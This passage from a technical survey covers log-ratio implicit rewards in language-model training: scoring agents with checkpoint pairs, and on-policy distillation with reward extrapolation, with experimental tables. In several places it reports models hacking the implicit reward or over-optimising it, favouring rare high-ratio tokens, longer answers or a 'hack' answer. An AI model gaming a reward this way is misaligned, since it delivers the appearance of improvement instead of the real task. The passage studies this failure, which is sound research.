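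*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the idea to agents that act over many turns. It describes PRIME as limited to tasks with pass-or-fail outcomes, and instead trains the step scorer with a DPO-style loss on pairs of trajectories for the same task. The reference in its log ratio is the old policy that generated the batch. When the environment is unpredictable, one trajectory in a pair may be better only by luck. The summed log ratios cannot represent that luck, so it adds noise to training.

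### Scoring agents with a checkpoint pair

Both of these methods train a scorer. In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), Oh, Li and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning has already produced one. They take a model after and before reinforcement learning (a checkpoint pair) and use the token log ratio between the two as a score, which they call the progress advantage. It requires no labels, further training or value for β.

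In their first test, Gemma4-4B and Qwen3.5-9B each attempted every task in four benchmarks eight times, and the log ratio was used to select one of each model's eight attempts. The benchmarks cover sequences of tool calls (BFCLv4), online shopping (WebShop), office and banking tasks (AgentDojo), and customer service (τ²-bench Airline). The figures are success rates in per cent. "Average attempt" is what picking at random would give, "single run" is one attempt with no randomness in generation, and "best possible" counts a task as solved if any of the eight attempts succeeded.

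| Benchmark and model | Average attempt | Single run | Chosen by log ratio | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv4, Gemma | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 22.0 |
| BFCLv4, Qwen | 38.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 48.0 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 41.6 | 32.0 | 45.0 | 53.0 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 26.4 | 21.0 | 42.0 | 49.0 |
| AgentDojo, Gemma | 38.8 | 48.5 | 43.3 | 48.5 |
| AgentDojo, Qwen | 89.0 | 94.8 | 91.8 | 94.8 |
| Airline, Gemma | 34.5 | 34.0 | 48.0 | 58.0 |
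| Airline, Qwen | 64.8 | 60.0 | 72.0 | 78.0 |
| Average, Gemma | 33.1 | 33.4 | 38.8 | 45.4 |
| Average, Qwen | 54.7 | 54.6 | 62.1 | 67.5 |

On average, the log ratio beat every other selection method, including ThinkPRM-14B, a process reward model trained on mathematical reasoning, which reached 33.6% and 54.9%. But its advantage over a single run came entirely from WebShop and Airline. Selecting from eight attempts did no better than one run without randomness on BFCLv4, and did worse on AgentDojo.

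The second test used each model's log ratio to predict which attempts at customer-service tasks had failed. Four models each attempted 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks once. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The log ratio was compared with Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted to read and judge each trajectory.

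| Model | Airline, log ratio | Airline, Sonnet judge | Retail, log ratio | Retail, Sonnet judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-4B | 0.865 | 0.615 | 0.690 | 0.852 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.720 | 0.726 | 0.678 | 0.899 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.715 | 0.864 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.799 | 0.715 | 0.664 | 0.656 |

The judge was far better on retail tasks for three of the four models, and slightly better on airline tasks for Qwen3.5-9B. Retail tasks often depend on one final action, such as an exchange, which a reader can perhaps check directly against the request. The airline results are uncertain. Qwen3-14B solved only six of those tasks (12%), and its 95% interval runs from 0.44 to 0.96. Oh and colleagues don't claim statistical significance in general.

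A checkpoint pair can also score another model's behaviour, because the advantage of an action doesn't depend on which model took it. Gemma's log ratios predicted whether Qwen3.5-9B's airline attempts succeeded with an AUROC of 0.754, slightly above that of Qwen's own log ratios. A third test used the lowest-scoring step to guess where a group of cooperating agents had made its decisive mistake. On one of the two sets of failures, this did almost as well as a model trained specifically for the task.

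### Does the reference help, and how should scores be combined?

Yuan and colleagues did no worse without the reference model, which raises the question of whether the policy's log-probability alone would also have worked for agents. Oh and colleagues compared the options across the eight failure-prediction settings. The log ratio averaged 0.732, the reference model's log-probability alone 0.695 and the policy's alone 0.679. This ordering supports the log ratio, but its lead of 0.037 over the untrained reference model is smaller than its spread between settings (0.059).

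An example from an airline task suggests that the reference corrects for text that is rare in general. The agent correctly refused to cancel a booking, but the policy's log-probability alone gave its tool calls low scores, probably because strings of that kind are rarer than ordinary prose. The tool calls also had low probability under the reference, and the log ratio was positive. Mathematical solutions may need this correction less, which could explain why Yuan and colleagues found no use for the reference. In either case, the log ratio is still sensitive to wording.

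A trajectory has thousands of token scores, so using them to predict failure requires a rule for combining them. Oh and colleagues tried 25 combinations, such as taking the mean or minimum over the tokens in each step and then over the steps. The best rule for airline tasks was to take the highest token score in each step and average over the steps. For retail tasks, it was to take the lowest token score in the last step. This matches how the scores develop, since those of successful and failed conversations separate at the beginning in airline tasks but only at the end in retail tasks.

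The main results use the best of the 25 rules for each benchmark and model, chosen on the same tasks used to measure success. Choosing the rule this way would usually let even a meaningless score beat the average attempt. With one fixed rule for all selection tasks, which the paper describes in two different ways, the log ratio's average rank worsens from 1.50 to 2.44, still first of eight methods. For predicting failure, its average rank worsens from 1.62 to 3.75, behind the Sonnet judge at 2.00 and slightly ahead of ThinkPRM-14B at 4.12.

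### A test with a known reference

Companies rarely release the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning started. For the Gemma and Qwen models, Oh and colleagues had to use the pretrained base model instead. The log ratio then splits into two parts:

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(a \mid s)} = \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(a \mid s)}$$

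The second part reflects changes from supervised fine-tuning and any other earlier stage, such as a habit of answering in a certain format. These changes need not be related to the reward used in reinforcement learning.

To measure the effect of this mismatch, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct themselves for 200 steps on two puzzle games, so they knew the true reference. Moves in Sokoban are deterministic, while in FrozenLake the intended move happens only 80% of the time. The trained model made 128 attempts at each of 64 new puzzles per game, and the team used the average log ratio to select one attempt per puzzle.

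In Sokoban, the true reference led to a successful attempt on every puzzle. The pretrained base model, used as a stand-in, improved on random choice by only 4.1 percentage points. A third reference, made by averaging the parameters of the base and trained models, recovered about 60% of the gap between the other two. Simple averaging isn't reliable, though. For Qwen3.5-9B on airline tasks, it mostly made predictions worse, while a more elaborate way of merging the parameters helped.

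In FrozenLake, all three references gave similar improvements, and all stayed far below the best possible choice. The theory predicts some of this shortfall, because the best possible choice includes attempts that succeeded by luck. An exact advantage leaves luck out, so even a perfect advantage score couldn't reliably identify those attempts.

The Sokoban results are the clearest evidence that the log ratio can identify good behaviour when the assumptions roughly hold. They also suggest that the scores for released models are weaker than they could be, since they mostly rely on a stand-in reference. Olmo3-7B is a partial exception, because its developers published the DPO checkpoint that preceded the final model. Its log ratios did well on airline tasks but were the worst of the four on retail. Because the four models also differ in other ways, these results are weak evidence about whether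 a closer reference helps.

### How far real training is from the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the trained model is the exact optimum of a KL-penalised objective. Oh and colleagues concede that outsiders can hardly test whether a released model is near this optimum, because companies don't publish the full training configuration. Computing the log ratio doesn't test it either, because any two models yield advantages for some reward.

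Many developers also train without a KL penalty and rely on clipping. Oh and colleagues argue that clipping has a similar effect. They prove that if every probability ratio between the policy and the reference stays within $1 \pm \varepsilon$, the KL divergence is at most about $\varepsilon^2/2$. But PPO clips the ratio to the old policy, not to the frozen reference, so training doesn't enforce this condition. Even if every token stayed within 20% of its reference probability, its log ratio would lie between −0.22 and 0.18, and no action could have a measured advantage outside that range.

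A small divergence isn't enough, because the log ratios must also be proportional to the advantages. Suppose a developer trains the toy reference model for one policy-gradient step with no penalty, and each answer has its own adjustable score. The step changes each score in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage. With a step of size 1, the scores change by −0.3 for A and +0.15 for both B and C, which gives log ratios of −0.20, 0.25 and 0.25. B and C have equal log ratios even though C's advantage is three times B's, because the reference model samples C a third as often. After brief training, a log ratio can therefore reflect how often the model sampled an action as well as how good the action was.

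These departures from the theory may be tolerable for the uses that Oh and colleagues tested, because in all of them the score only ranks finished behaviour and no model trains to raise it. Choosing the best of eight attempts moves the distribution of outcomes by at most 1.2 nats of KL divergence, and the best of 128 by at most 3.9, so selection has few chances to find behaviour that scores well for the wrong reasons.

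Rafailov and colleagues used beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable, on DPO models trained to summarise Reddit posts. If DPO training reaches its optimum, this is equivalent to searching for answers with a high sum of reward and β times the reference model's log-probability. Keeping five partial answers raised the win rate by 10 to 15%. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which the team interprets as a sign of over-optimisation.

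## What happens when a model is trained to maximise the log ratio?

Training can change the policy in any way that raises the log ratio, whereas selection only chooses among finished attempts. If the log ratio between two frozen models is the only reward, the best policy always gives the answer with the largest ratio, even if both models would give it very rarely.

Suppose reinforcement learning has raised the probability of one token from 0.5 to 0.8 and that of a rare token from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-4}$. A third token holds the remaining probability, which has fallen from about 0.5 to 0.2. The log ratios of the first two tokens are 0.47 and 6.9. A policy that maximises the log ratio therefore always picks the rare token, even though the trained model picks it only once in 10,000 tries. Samples from the trained model have an average log ratio of only 0.19, compared with 6.9 for this policy.

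The log ratio is 6.9 whether the rare token is a real improvement that training had only begun to make more likely or a side effect of updates to other tokens, which share the same parameters.

### On-policy distillation as KL-penalised training

A KL penalty restrains this kind of training, and with one particular weight the result is a method that developers already use widely. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and learns to match a teacher's probability for each token. The student is the policy, and training minimises its KL divergence from the teacher, $\pi_T$. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, add and subtract the log-probability of a third model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which gives

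$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The right-hand side is the KL-penalised objective with β = 1 and the log ratio between teacher and reference as the reward. The reference probability appears in both the reward and the KL penalty and cancels, so any model can serve as the reference without changing the training, and the optimum is the teacher.

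Yang and colleagues cite two uses of plain on-policy distillation in developers' technical reports. The MiMo-V2-Flash report (2026) describes merging several models, each trained by reinforcement learning in one domain, back into a single model. The Qwen3 report (2025) describes using a larger model to teach smaller ones.

### Going past the teacher

Yang and colleagues then multiply the reward by a factor λ:

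$$J(\pi) = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The usual formula gives the optimum:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\lambda} = \pi_T(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\lambda - 1}$$

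This is the reference model at λ = 0 and the teacher at λ = 1. Values in between give a mixture of the two. Values above 1 continue past the teacher in the direction that training had moved it, which Yang and colleagues call reward extrapolation. When λ differs from 1, the reference no longer cancels, so the choice of reference matters.

Extrapolation is clearly justified when the teacher is an exact KL-penalised optimum. Its log ratios are then the rewards divided by β, minus a constant, so multiplying them by λ has the same effect as dividing β by λ. In the toy case, suppose the teacher is the β = 1 optimum, which answers A, B and C with probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Extrapolating with λ = 4 gives the β = 0.25 optimum, which answers C 95% of the time, even if C is a hack. The average reward rises from 1.06 to 1.94, although the extrapolation uses only the log ratios and not the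 rewards themselves.

The result is worse for the three tokens from the start of this section. At λ = 2, the rare token's weight before normalisation is its probability under the teacher times 1,000, or $10^{-4} \times 1{,}000 = 0.1$.

| λ | First token (0.5 → 0.8) | Third token (0.5 → 0.2) | Rare token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0000001 |
| 1 (teacher) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.0001 |
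| 1.25 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.0005 |
| 1.5 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.98 |

Up to about λ = 1.5, extrapolation mostly strengthens the teacher's preference for the first token, but by λ = 3 the rare token has most of the probability. Small probabilities also add up over a long answer. If a solution had 1,000 positions like this one, the rare token would appear at least once in 10% of the teacher's solutions, 41% of the λ = 1.25 optimum's and 94% of the λ = 1.5 optimum's.

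In practice, training code simplifies this by crediting each token only with its own log ratio, not those of the tokens that follow. The optimum is still the teacher at λ = 1, but it shifts slightly at other values because the code extrapolates and normalises each token separately. In the toy case with λ = 4, where B and C share a first token, A would keep a probability of 0.7% instead of 0.2%.

### Small gains that do not always repeat

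Yang and colleagues made two teachers from Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, one trained on 57,000 mathematics problems and the other on 25,000 programming problems. They then distilled each teacher back into the original model, which also served as the reference. Each run took 50 steps with 1,024 answers per step, and λ ranged from 0.25 to 1.5 across runs. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on four sets of competition mathematics problems and three sets of programming problems. In the last two columns, the teachers had 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning, up from 500 for mathematics and 300 for code.

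| | Mathematics | Code | Mathematics, longer-trained teacher | Code, longer-trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 15.4 | 52.4 | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 | 51.9 | 63.1 |
| Plain distillation (λ = 1) | 46.5 | 60.8 | 51.7 | 62.9 |
| Extrapolation (λ = 1.25) | 48.0 | 62.1 | 52.2 | 64.3 |

As λ increased from 0 to 1, accuracy and answer length both rose steadily towards the teacher's. At λ = 1.25, the student beat its teacher. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning brought the mathematics teacher only to 46.9%, so a little more training wouldn't fully account for the student's gain. With the longer-trained teacher, however, the lead in mathematics shrank from 2.0 points to 0.3.

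At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and accuracy fell. Answers kept getting longer as λ rose. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student was hacking the implicit reward by favouring tokens with excessively large log ratios, and that answers may have grown longer because of the known length bias of summed log ratios. They did not test either explanation.

The teachers were trained with a KL coefficient of zero, so the argument that extrapolation amounts to lowering β doesn't strictly apply to them, and the gains at λ = 1.25 are an empirical finding.

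*REOPD* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same student and similar data. λ = 1.25 again scored higher than plain distillation in mathematics (47.5% against 46.3%), but it scored lower in code (61.7% against 62.6%), where the best value was 1.5 (63.6%). When one student learned from both teachers, 1.25 was best for code and tied with 1.75 for mathematics. A developer would have to find λ again for each setting, which takes a full training run per value.

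Sun and colleagues propose choosing λ separately for each token. Their method leaves plain distillation unchanged and extrapolates only where student and teacher already give the sampled token nearly the same probability. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.80 and the student 0.78, about 95% of the permitted extrapolation remains; if the student gives it 0.70, about 26% remains. The method scored 47.7% in mathematics and 63.5% in code, close to the scores from the best fixed λ for each, without having to search for λ. Sun and colleagues point out that agreement between the two models is not evidence that a token is correct.

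*The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable test. It used four pairs of models, each a base model and the same model after reinforcement learning, and distilled the second back into the first. The figures are average accuracy on three sets of competition mathematics problems, over three runs for each trained student.

| Model | Student before | Teacher | Plain distillation | Extrapolation (λ = 1.25) |
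|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 39.0 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.8 | 65.6 | 59.2 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.0 | 13.0 | 1.1 | 7.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.1 | 18.0 | 12.9 | 12.2 |

Students trained with extrapolation scored below the teacher every time, and on Qwen3-4B the student ended 14 points worse than before training. Plain distillation also damaged the last three students, so some of the damage came from something in this set-up that affects every method of this kind. The runs lasted 500 steps, ten times as long as those of Yang and colleagues, who had warned that more steps may reduce generalisation. On R1-Distill-1.5B, the λ = 1.25 run peaked by step 150 and then declined.

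In a sweep over λ on that model, accuracy fell from 52.9% at λ = 1 to 46.2% at λ = 2. The share of answers in the required format fell from 92% at λ = 0.5 to 64% at λ = 2, and answers grew to 8,700 tokens.

### The teacher's base or the student's?

When teacher and student come from the same checkpoint, that checkpoint is the natural reference. When a large teacher trains a small student, the reference could be either the student's own starting checkpoint or the large model from which the teacher's reinforcement learning began. As with the stand-in references for checkpoint pairs, the log ratio against the student's checkpoint mixes what reinforcement learning changed with every other difference between the large and small models, including style and knowledge the small model lacks. Extrapolation exaggerates these other differences along with the changes from reinforcement learning.

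The two references can move a token's probability in opposite directions. *D²-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) gives an example with two possible tokens. The student's checkpoint gives the first token a probability of 0.1, the teacher's base gives it 0.5, and the teacher, after reinforcement learning, gives it 0.3. With λ = 2, extrapolating from the student's checkpoint raises the probability from the teacher's 0.3 to 0.62, while extrapolating from the teacher's base lowers it to 0.16.

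Yang and colleagues tested both reference models with Qwen3-1.7B as the student and their two 4B teachers. Using the teacher's base as the reference gave consistently better results in mathematics and code, but companies often withhold that checkpoint, and running the larger model takes more compute. The student's checkpoint still works to some extent. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher whose base was unavailable, extrapolation from the student's checkpoint raised Qwen3-4B to 45.3%, compared with 42.6% for plain distillation.

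### Moving a small model's training into a larger one

Plain distillation assumes that the teacher is worth imitating. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the teacher is often weaker than the student. Reinforcement learning is cheaper on a small model, and the aim is to reuse what it changed there. Their method, Direct-OPD, takes the log ratio between the small model after and before reinforcement learning as the reward, and penalises the student's divergence from its own starting checkpoint, $\pi_S$. With α for the penalty weight, the optimum is

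$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_S(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{T,\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Suppose the small teacher is again the β = 1 optimum of the toy case. A better student starts with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for A, B and C, so its average reward is 1.5. Plain distillation would turn the student into the teacher and lower its average reward to 1.06. Direct-OPD with α = 1 multiplies the student's probabilities by the teacher's ratios. This gives probabilities of 0.02, 0.15 and 0.83, which raise the average reward to 1.81.

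The main experiments used R1-Distill-1.5B as the small model and JustRL-1.5B, the same model after reinforcement learning, as the teacher. The figures are percentage accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 problems of AIME, an American school mathematics competition.

| | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
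| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

The teacher scored 51.3% and 37.5%, so two of the three students were better than it from the start. Plain distillation from this teacher lowered R1-Distill-7B's score on the 2024 problems from 56.7% to roughly 50%. The gain for Qwen3-1.7B took about four hours on eight A100 processors, not counting the reinforcement learning of the small model. When Feng and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning themselves, 1,500 steps took about 160 hours on 32 processors, half the time the 7B model needed.

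Direct-OPD depends on the log ratio being informative about text that neither small model wrote. Feng and colleagues varied α and found that the best value differed between pairs of teacher and student. The log-ratio reward tracked accuracy well in one setting, but in another the run with the higher reward was less accurate. Part of the difficulty is that the scale of the reward depends on β. A teacher trained to its optimum with β = 0.25 has log ratios four times as large for the same rewards as one trained with β = 1, and an outsider can't recover β from the two checkpoints.

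The solution is to adjust α during training. The code raises α by 1% when the average reward in a batch is positive and lowers it by 1% when the average is negative. After an initial phase, the average reward drifts towards zero and stays there. On this evidence, a method that uses the log ratio as a reward works best when training does not maximise that reward.

Training on longer answers also lowered accuracy. With α fixed at 1, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 48.8% on the two AIME sets after 40 steps on answers cut off at 2,000 tokens, and 45.6% with a limit of 6,000. On a fixed set of long answers, the student trained with the 6,000-token limit had moved further in the direction of the teacher's changes, but it was still less accurate. Feng and colleagues suggest a plausible cause, though they did not isolate it. Late in a long answer, the student's text may be so unlike anything the small models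 would write that their log ratio is large but meaningless.

### A limit on the distance from the teacher

Fang and colleagues object that a fixed λ does not determine how far the student must move to reach its target. Setting λ = 1.25 changes the target little where the teacher and reference differ slightly, but can move it far from anything the teacher would do where they differ a lot. They are also concerned that an average can miss large errors in the log ratio on rare tokens. Suppose a group of tokens has a combined teacher probability of one in 10,000 and a log ratio that is too high by 9.2, while every other score is right. The root-mean-square error, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, is only 0.09. Yet adding these scores once to the teacher's log-probabilities gives the group half of the total probability.

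Their method, D²-OPD, sets the direction and the distance separately. At each position, it builds a target distribution $q$ from the teacher's 16 likeliest tokens. The target favours tokens with high log ratios, subject to

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_T) \le \varepsilon$$

The solution is again the teacher's probability times the exponential of a multiple of the score, and a quick search finds the largest multiple that stays within the limit. In the main experiments, a softer penalty also caps the multiple at 19, which is comparable to λ = 20. D²-OPD therefore extrapolates much more strongly than the earlier methods wherever the limit allows it.

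This caps rare tokens in the same way that a limit on divergence from the reference model caps rare behaviour. In the simpler, slightly looser form that Fang and colleagues use, a group of tokens with teacher probability $\rho$ can receive a probability of at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon + \log 2}{\log(1/\rho)}$$

For the rare token, with $\rho = 10^{-4}$ and ε = 1, this is 18%. The λ = 2 target from the table above gives the token 7% and is only 0.46 nats from the teacher, so the limit would allow it. The limit would rule out the λ = 3 target, which is about 9 nats away. It therefore prevents rare tokens from taking over completely but still permits their probabilities to increase several hundredfold. Because the limit applies separately at each position, the divergence over a whole answer can also be large.

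The method's direction is a weighted combination of the log ratio against the teacher's base and the log ratio against the student's starting checkpoint, with more weight on the ratio whose reference model is closer to the teacher. The student $\pi$ then learns the target $q$ by minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$, which reverses the order of the arguments in ordinary on-policy distillation. This divergence averages over the target's choices, so it produces a strong update even for tokens the student almost never picks.

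The tests used three pairs of Qwen3 models and three sets of competition mathematics problems. Each figure is an average accuracy from a single training run.

| | 8B into 4B-Base | 4B into 1.7B-Base | 30B into 8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before | 19.6 | 4.8 | 27.4 |
| Plain distillation | 27.6 | 14.2 | 38.9 |
| Extrapolation (λ = 1.25) | 32.1 | 20.0 | 33.8 |
| Direct-OPD | 34.1 | 18.3 | 44.5 |
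| D²-OPD | 47.2 | 22.3 | 46.3 |
| Teacher | 77.8 | 34.7 | 78.4 |

D²-OPD scored highest in all three pairs, though its lead was large only in the first, and every student remained far below its teacher. For the first pair, Fang and colleagues also ran ordinary extrapolation at other values of λ. It scored 23.3% at λ = 2. At λ = 1, where it should be the same as plain distillation, it scored 26.1%, while plain distillation scored 27.6%, so differences of a point or two may come from chance or from the code.

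They then removed parts of D²-OPD one at a time, again with the first pair.

| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 47.2 |
| Without the softer penalty | 45.6 |
| Without the hard limit | 43.3 |
| Without either | 42.7 |
| Student's checkpoint as the only reference | 45.1 |
| Teacher's base as the only reference | 44.3 |
| Ordinary order of the KL divergence | 44.4 |
| No extrapolation | 34.2 |

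Extrapolation itself has the largest effect, and the limit adds about 4 points. Without either restraint, the multiple can reach 10,000. The target then puts almost all its probability on whichever of the teacher's 16 most likely tokens has the highest score, which is close to the unrestrained optimum described at the start. Training towards this target still gave 8.5 points more than no extrapolation, though a single epoch probably leaves the student well short of it. Contrary to the earlier finding of Yang and colleagues, the student's checkpoint did better than the teacher's base as the only reference, but by less than a point.

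In the third pair, however, loosening the limit from ε = 1 to ε = 16, the loosest value tested, raised accuracy from 43.2% to 48.5%. A limit of 16 nats is loose enough for the target to put all its probability on a token that the teacher picks about once in nine million tries. The evidence for limiting distance therefore comes mainly from the first pair.

### What causes the failures?

In these experiments, accuracy fell when λ was too high, answers became longer and more often broke the required format, and a higher log-ratio reward sometimes came with lower accuracy. These results are all consistent with the student learning to favour tokens with mistakenly large ratios, but Yang and colleagues did not check which tokens were responsible.

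Li and colleagues argue instead that sampling noise causes the damage. Standard implementations estimate each update from the one token the student sampled. Once the student matches the teacher, plain distillation gives every token an advantage of zero, so no noise remains. Extrapolation still adds (λ − 1) times the log ratio between teacher and reference to the advantage. At λ = 2 in the three-token example, this term is +0.47, −0.92 or +6.9, depending on which token the student samples. Its variance grows with $(\lambda - 1)^2$, and on R1-Distill-1.5B the total variance rose 12.6-fold between λ = 1 and λ = 2.

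They avoid this noise by extrapolating the network's internal representations, which they can compute exactly. The student learns to match the teacher's representation plus a quarter of the change that reinforcement learning had made to it. This method scored 56.4% on R1-Distill-1.5B and slightly beat the teacher on average for all four models, though for three of them the margin was smaller than the variation between runs. The method requires the student and teacher to share an architecture and a starting checkpoint.

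D²-OPD gives the noise explanation some support. It also computes its targets without sampling tokens. With the hard limit removed, it still scored 43.3% at a strength comparable to λ = 20, while ordinary extrapolation was already below plain distillation at λ = 2. But the two methods differ in other ways, including the order of the divergence. Noise also can't be the whole explanation. Direct-OPD averages its reward over the student's most likely tokens at each position, which removes most of the noise from sampling a single token, and its reward still stopped tracking accuracy.

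The most direct evidence that the log ratio can mislead comes from plain distillation. Before training, *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) sampled answers from a student, ranked them by the average advantage the teacher gave their tokens, and split them into ten groups. With JustRL as the teacher, higher-ranked groups contained more correct answers and no severe repetition. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, the pattern reversed, and some rare, pathological answers ranked near the top. Distillation then made those answers common. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B produced a similar failure.

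This happened at λ = 1, where the optimal policy is the teacher itself, so a KL penalty at the standard weight was already in place. One possible reason is that training used the shortcut of crediting each token only with its own ratio. As with Mixtral's empty messages, a teacher that would rarely start a loop may still assign high probability to each step once the loop has begun.

### Errors in structured output

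Nearly all of these tests use mathematics or code. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead studied how a known mistake passes from teacher to student in structured output. They trained teachers to close a JSON list one item too early in about 20% of cases. The students made this mistake at most once in 808 samples.

After 42 steps of ordinary on-policy distillation, the students' error rate had risen by less than 0.05 percentage points in every model family. With the opposite order of the KL divergence, it rose by 13 to 23 points. Two kinds of error in database queries showed the same contrast. The ordinary update for a token is proportional to the student's own probability of picking it, so the probability of a token that the student almost never picks hardly changes. To test this explanation, the researchers enlarged the ordinary update to match its size under the opposite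 order, but only at the point where the list could end early, and the students then learned the mistake.

This slowing effect helps explain why extrapolation at λ = 1.25 does not immediately fill answers with rare tokens, whatever its optimum. But it mostly delays the problem. Over 210 steps, three of eight Qwen3 runs picked up the mistake, and students that already made it in as few as 0.11% of samples picked it up within the original 42 steps.

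Extrapolation then makes the mistake more common than in the teacher. Suppose the teacher ends the list early 20% of the time and the student's starting checkpoint does so 0.07% of the time. At λ = 1.4, the optimal policy ends it early 72% of the time. In the experiments at that value, the error rate did not rise within 42 steps for five of six student–teacher pairs. For the sixth, with Qwen3.5-0.8B as the student, it rose by 24 points on average, with an interval from 0 to 70. This would fit a few runs adopting the mistake far more often than the teacher and the rest not at all.

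D²-OPD uses the order of the divergence that spread these mistakes quickly. This order helps a student learn good tokens it rarely picks, but it may equally help the student learn the teacher's occasional errors. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematics tests do not check whether the student inherits undesirable behaviour from the teacher.

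## Which model should be the reference, and should it stay frozen?

The reference model is usually the checkpoint from which the policy starts training. That checkpoint is always available, but using it as the reference keeps the policy close to the behaviour that training is supposed to improve. Developers have tried replacing it with a better model, updating it during training, and training without a reference model.

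### A stronger model as the reference

The KL-penalised optimum is the reference model's distribution reweighted by reward, so a better reference gives a better optimum at the same β. In the toy case at β = 1, the optimum has an average reward of 1.06. If the reference gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the average would be 1.81, and the optimum would be closer to its reference (0.13 nats instead of 0.30).

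In DPO, the reference determines how far training has to separate the two answers in a pair. Let $\Delta_\theta$ be the policy's log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the same difference under the reference model. DPO's margin is then $\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Suppose the policy starts at the usual toy probabilities and a person prefers C to B. If the reference is the policy's own starting checkpoint, the margin starts at 0 and the update is scaled by 0.5, whereas with the stronger reference the margin starts at −1.79 and the update is scaled by 0.86. If C wins 73% of many such comparisons, training with the stronger reference stops when C is 5.4 times as likely as B, compared with 0.9 times with the starting checkpoint.

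Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tried two more capable models as references for 7-billion-parameter models. A stronger reference helped only when it was similar to the model being trained, and they think this similarity depends on architecture or pretraining data. The reference and the trained model did not need to share a tokeniser, which splits text into tokens. Similarity probably matters partly because the log ratio against an unrelated model includes many differences in wording that have nothing to do with preferences.

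A developer may not have a suitable stronger model, but the preferred answers in a dataset are, on average, better than the reference model's own. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, therefore use the distribution of preferred answers, $\pi_w$, as the reference. They also subtract $\beta \log \pi_l$ from the reward, where $\pi_l$ is the distribution of rejected answers. The optimum becomes

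$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)} \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$$

Nobody knows $\pi_w$ or $\pi_l$, but a classifier trained to tell preferred answers from rejected ones can estimate their ratio.

If the same model wrote both answers in every pair, its probabilities appear in both distributions and cancel in that ratio. In the toy case, the preferred answers are A, B and C in proportions 0.47, 0.37 and 0.16, and the rejected ones in proportions 0.73, 0.23 and 0.04. The ratios are 0.65, 1.60 and 3.95, which are the odds that each answer wins a comparison. The original 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have cancelled, so the ratio, unlike a language model, would give a fluent answer and a meaningless string the same weight if people liked them equally little. Jang and colleagues show that their final loss matches that of SimPO, a method without a reference model, except that the classifier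 sets a separate target margin for each pair.

### A reference that follows the policy

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) describes two ways to update the reference during preference training. A hard update copies the policy into the reference after a fixed number of steps. A soft update moves the reference's parameters a fraction of the way towards the policy's at every step. The paper applies both to DPO, IPO and KTO.

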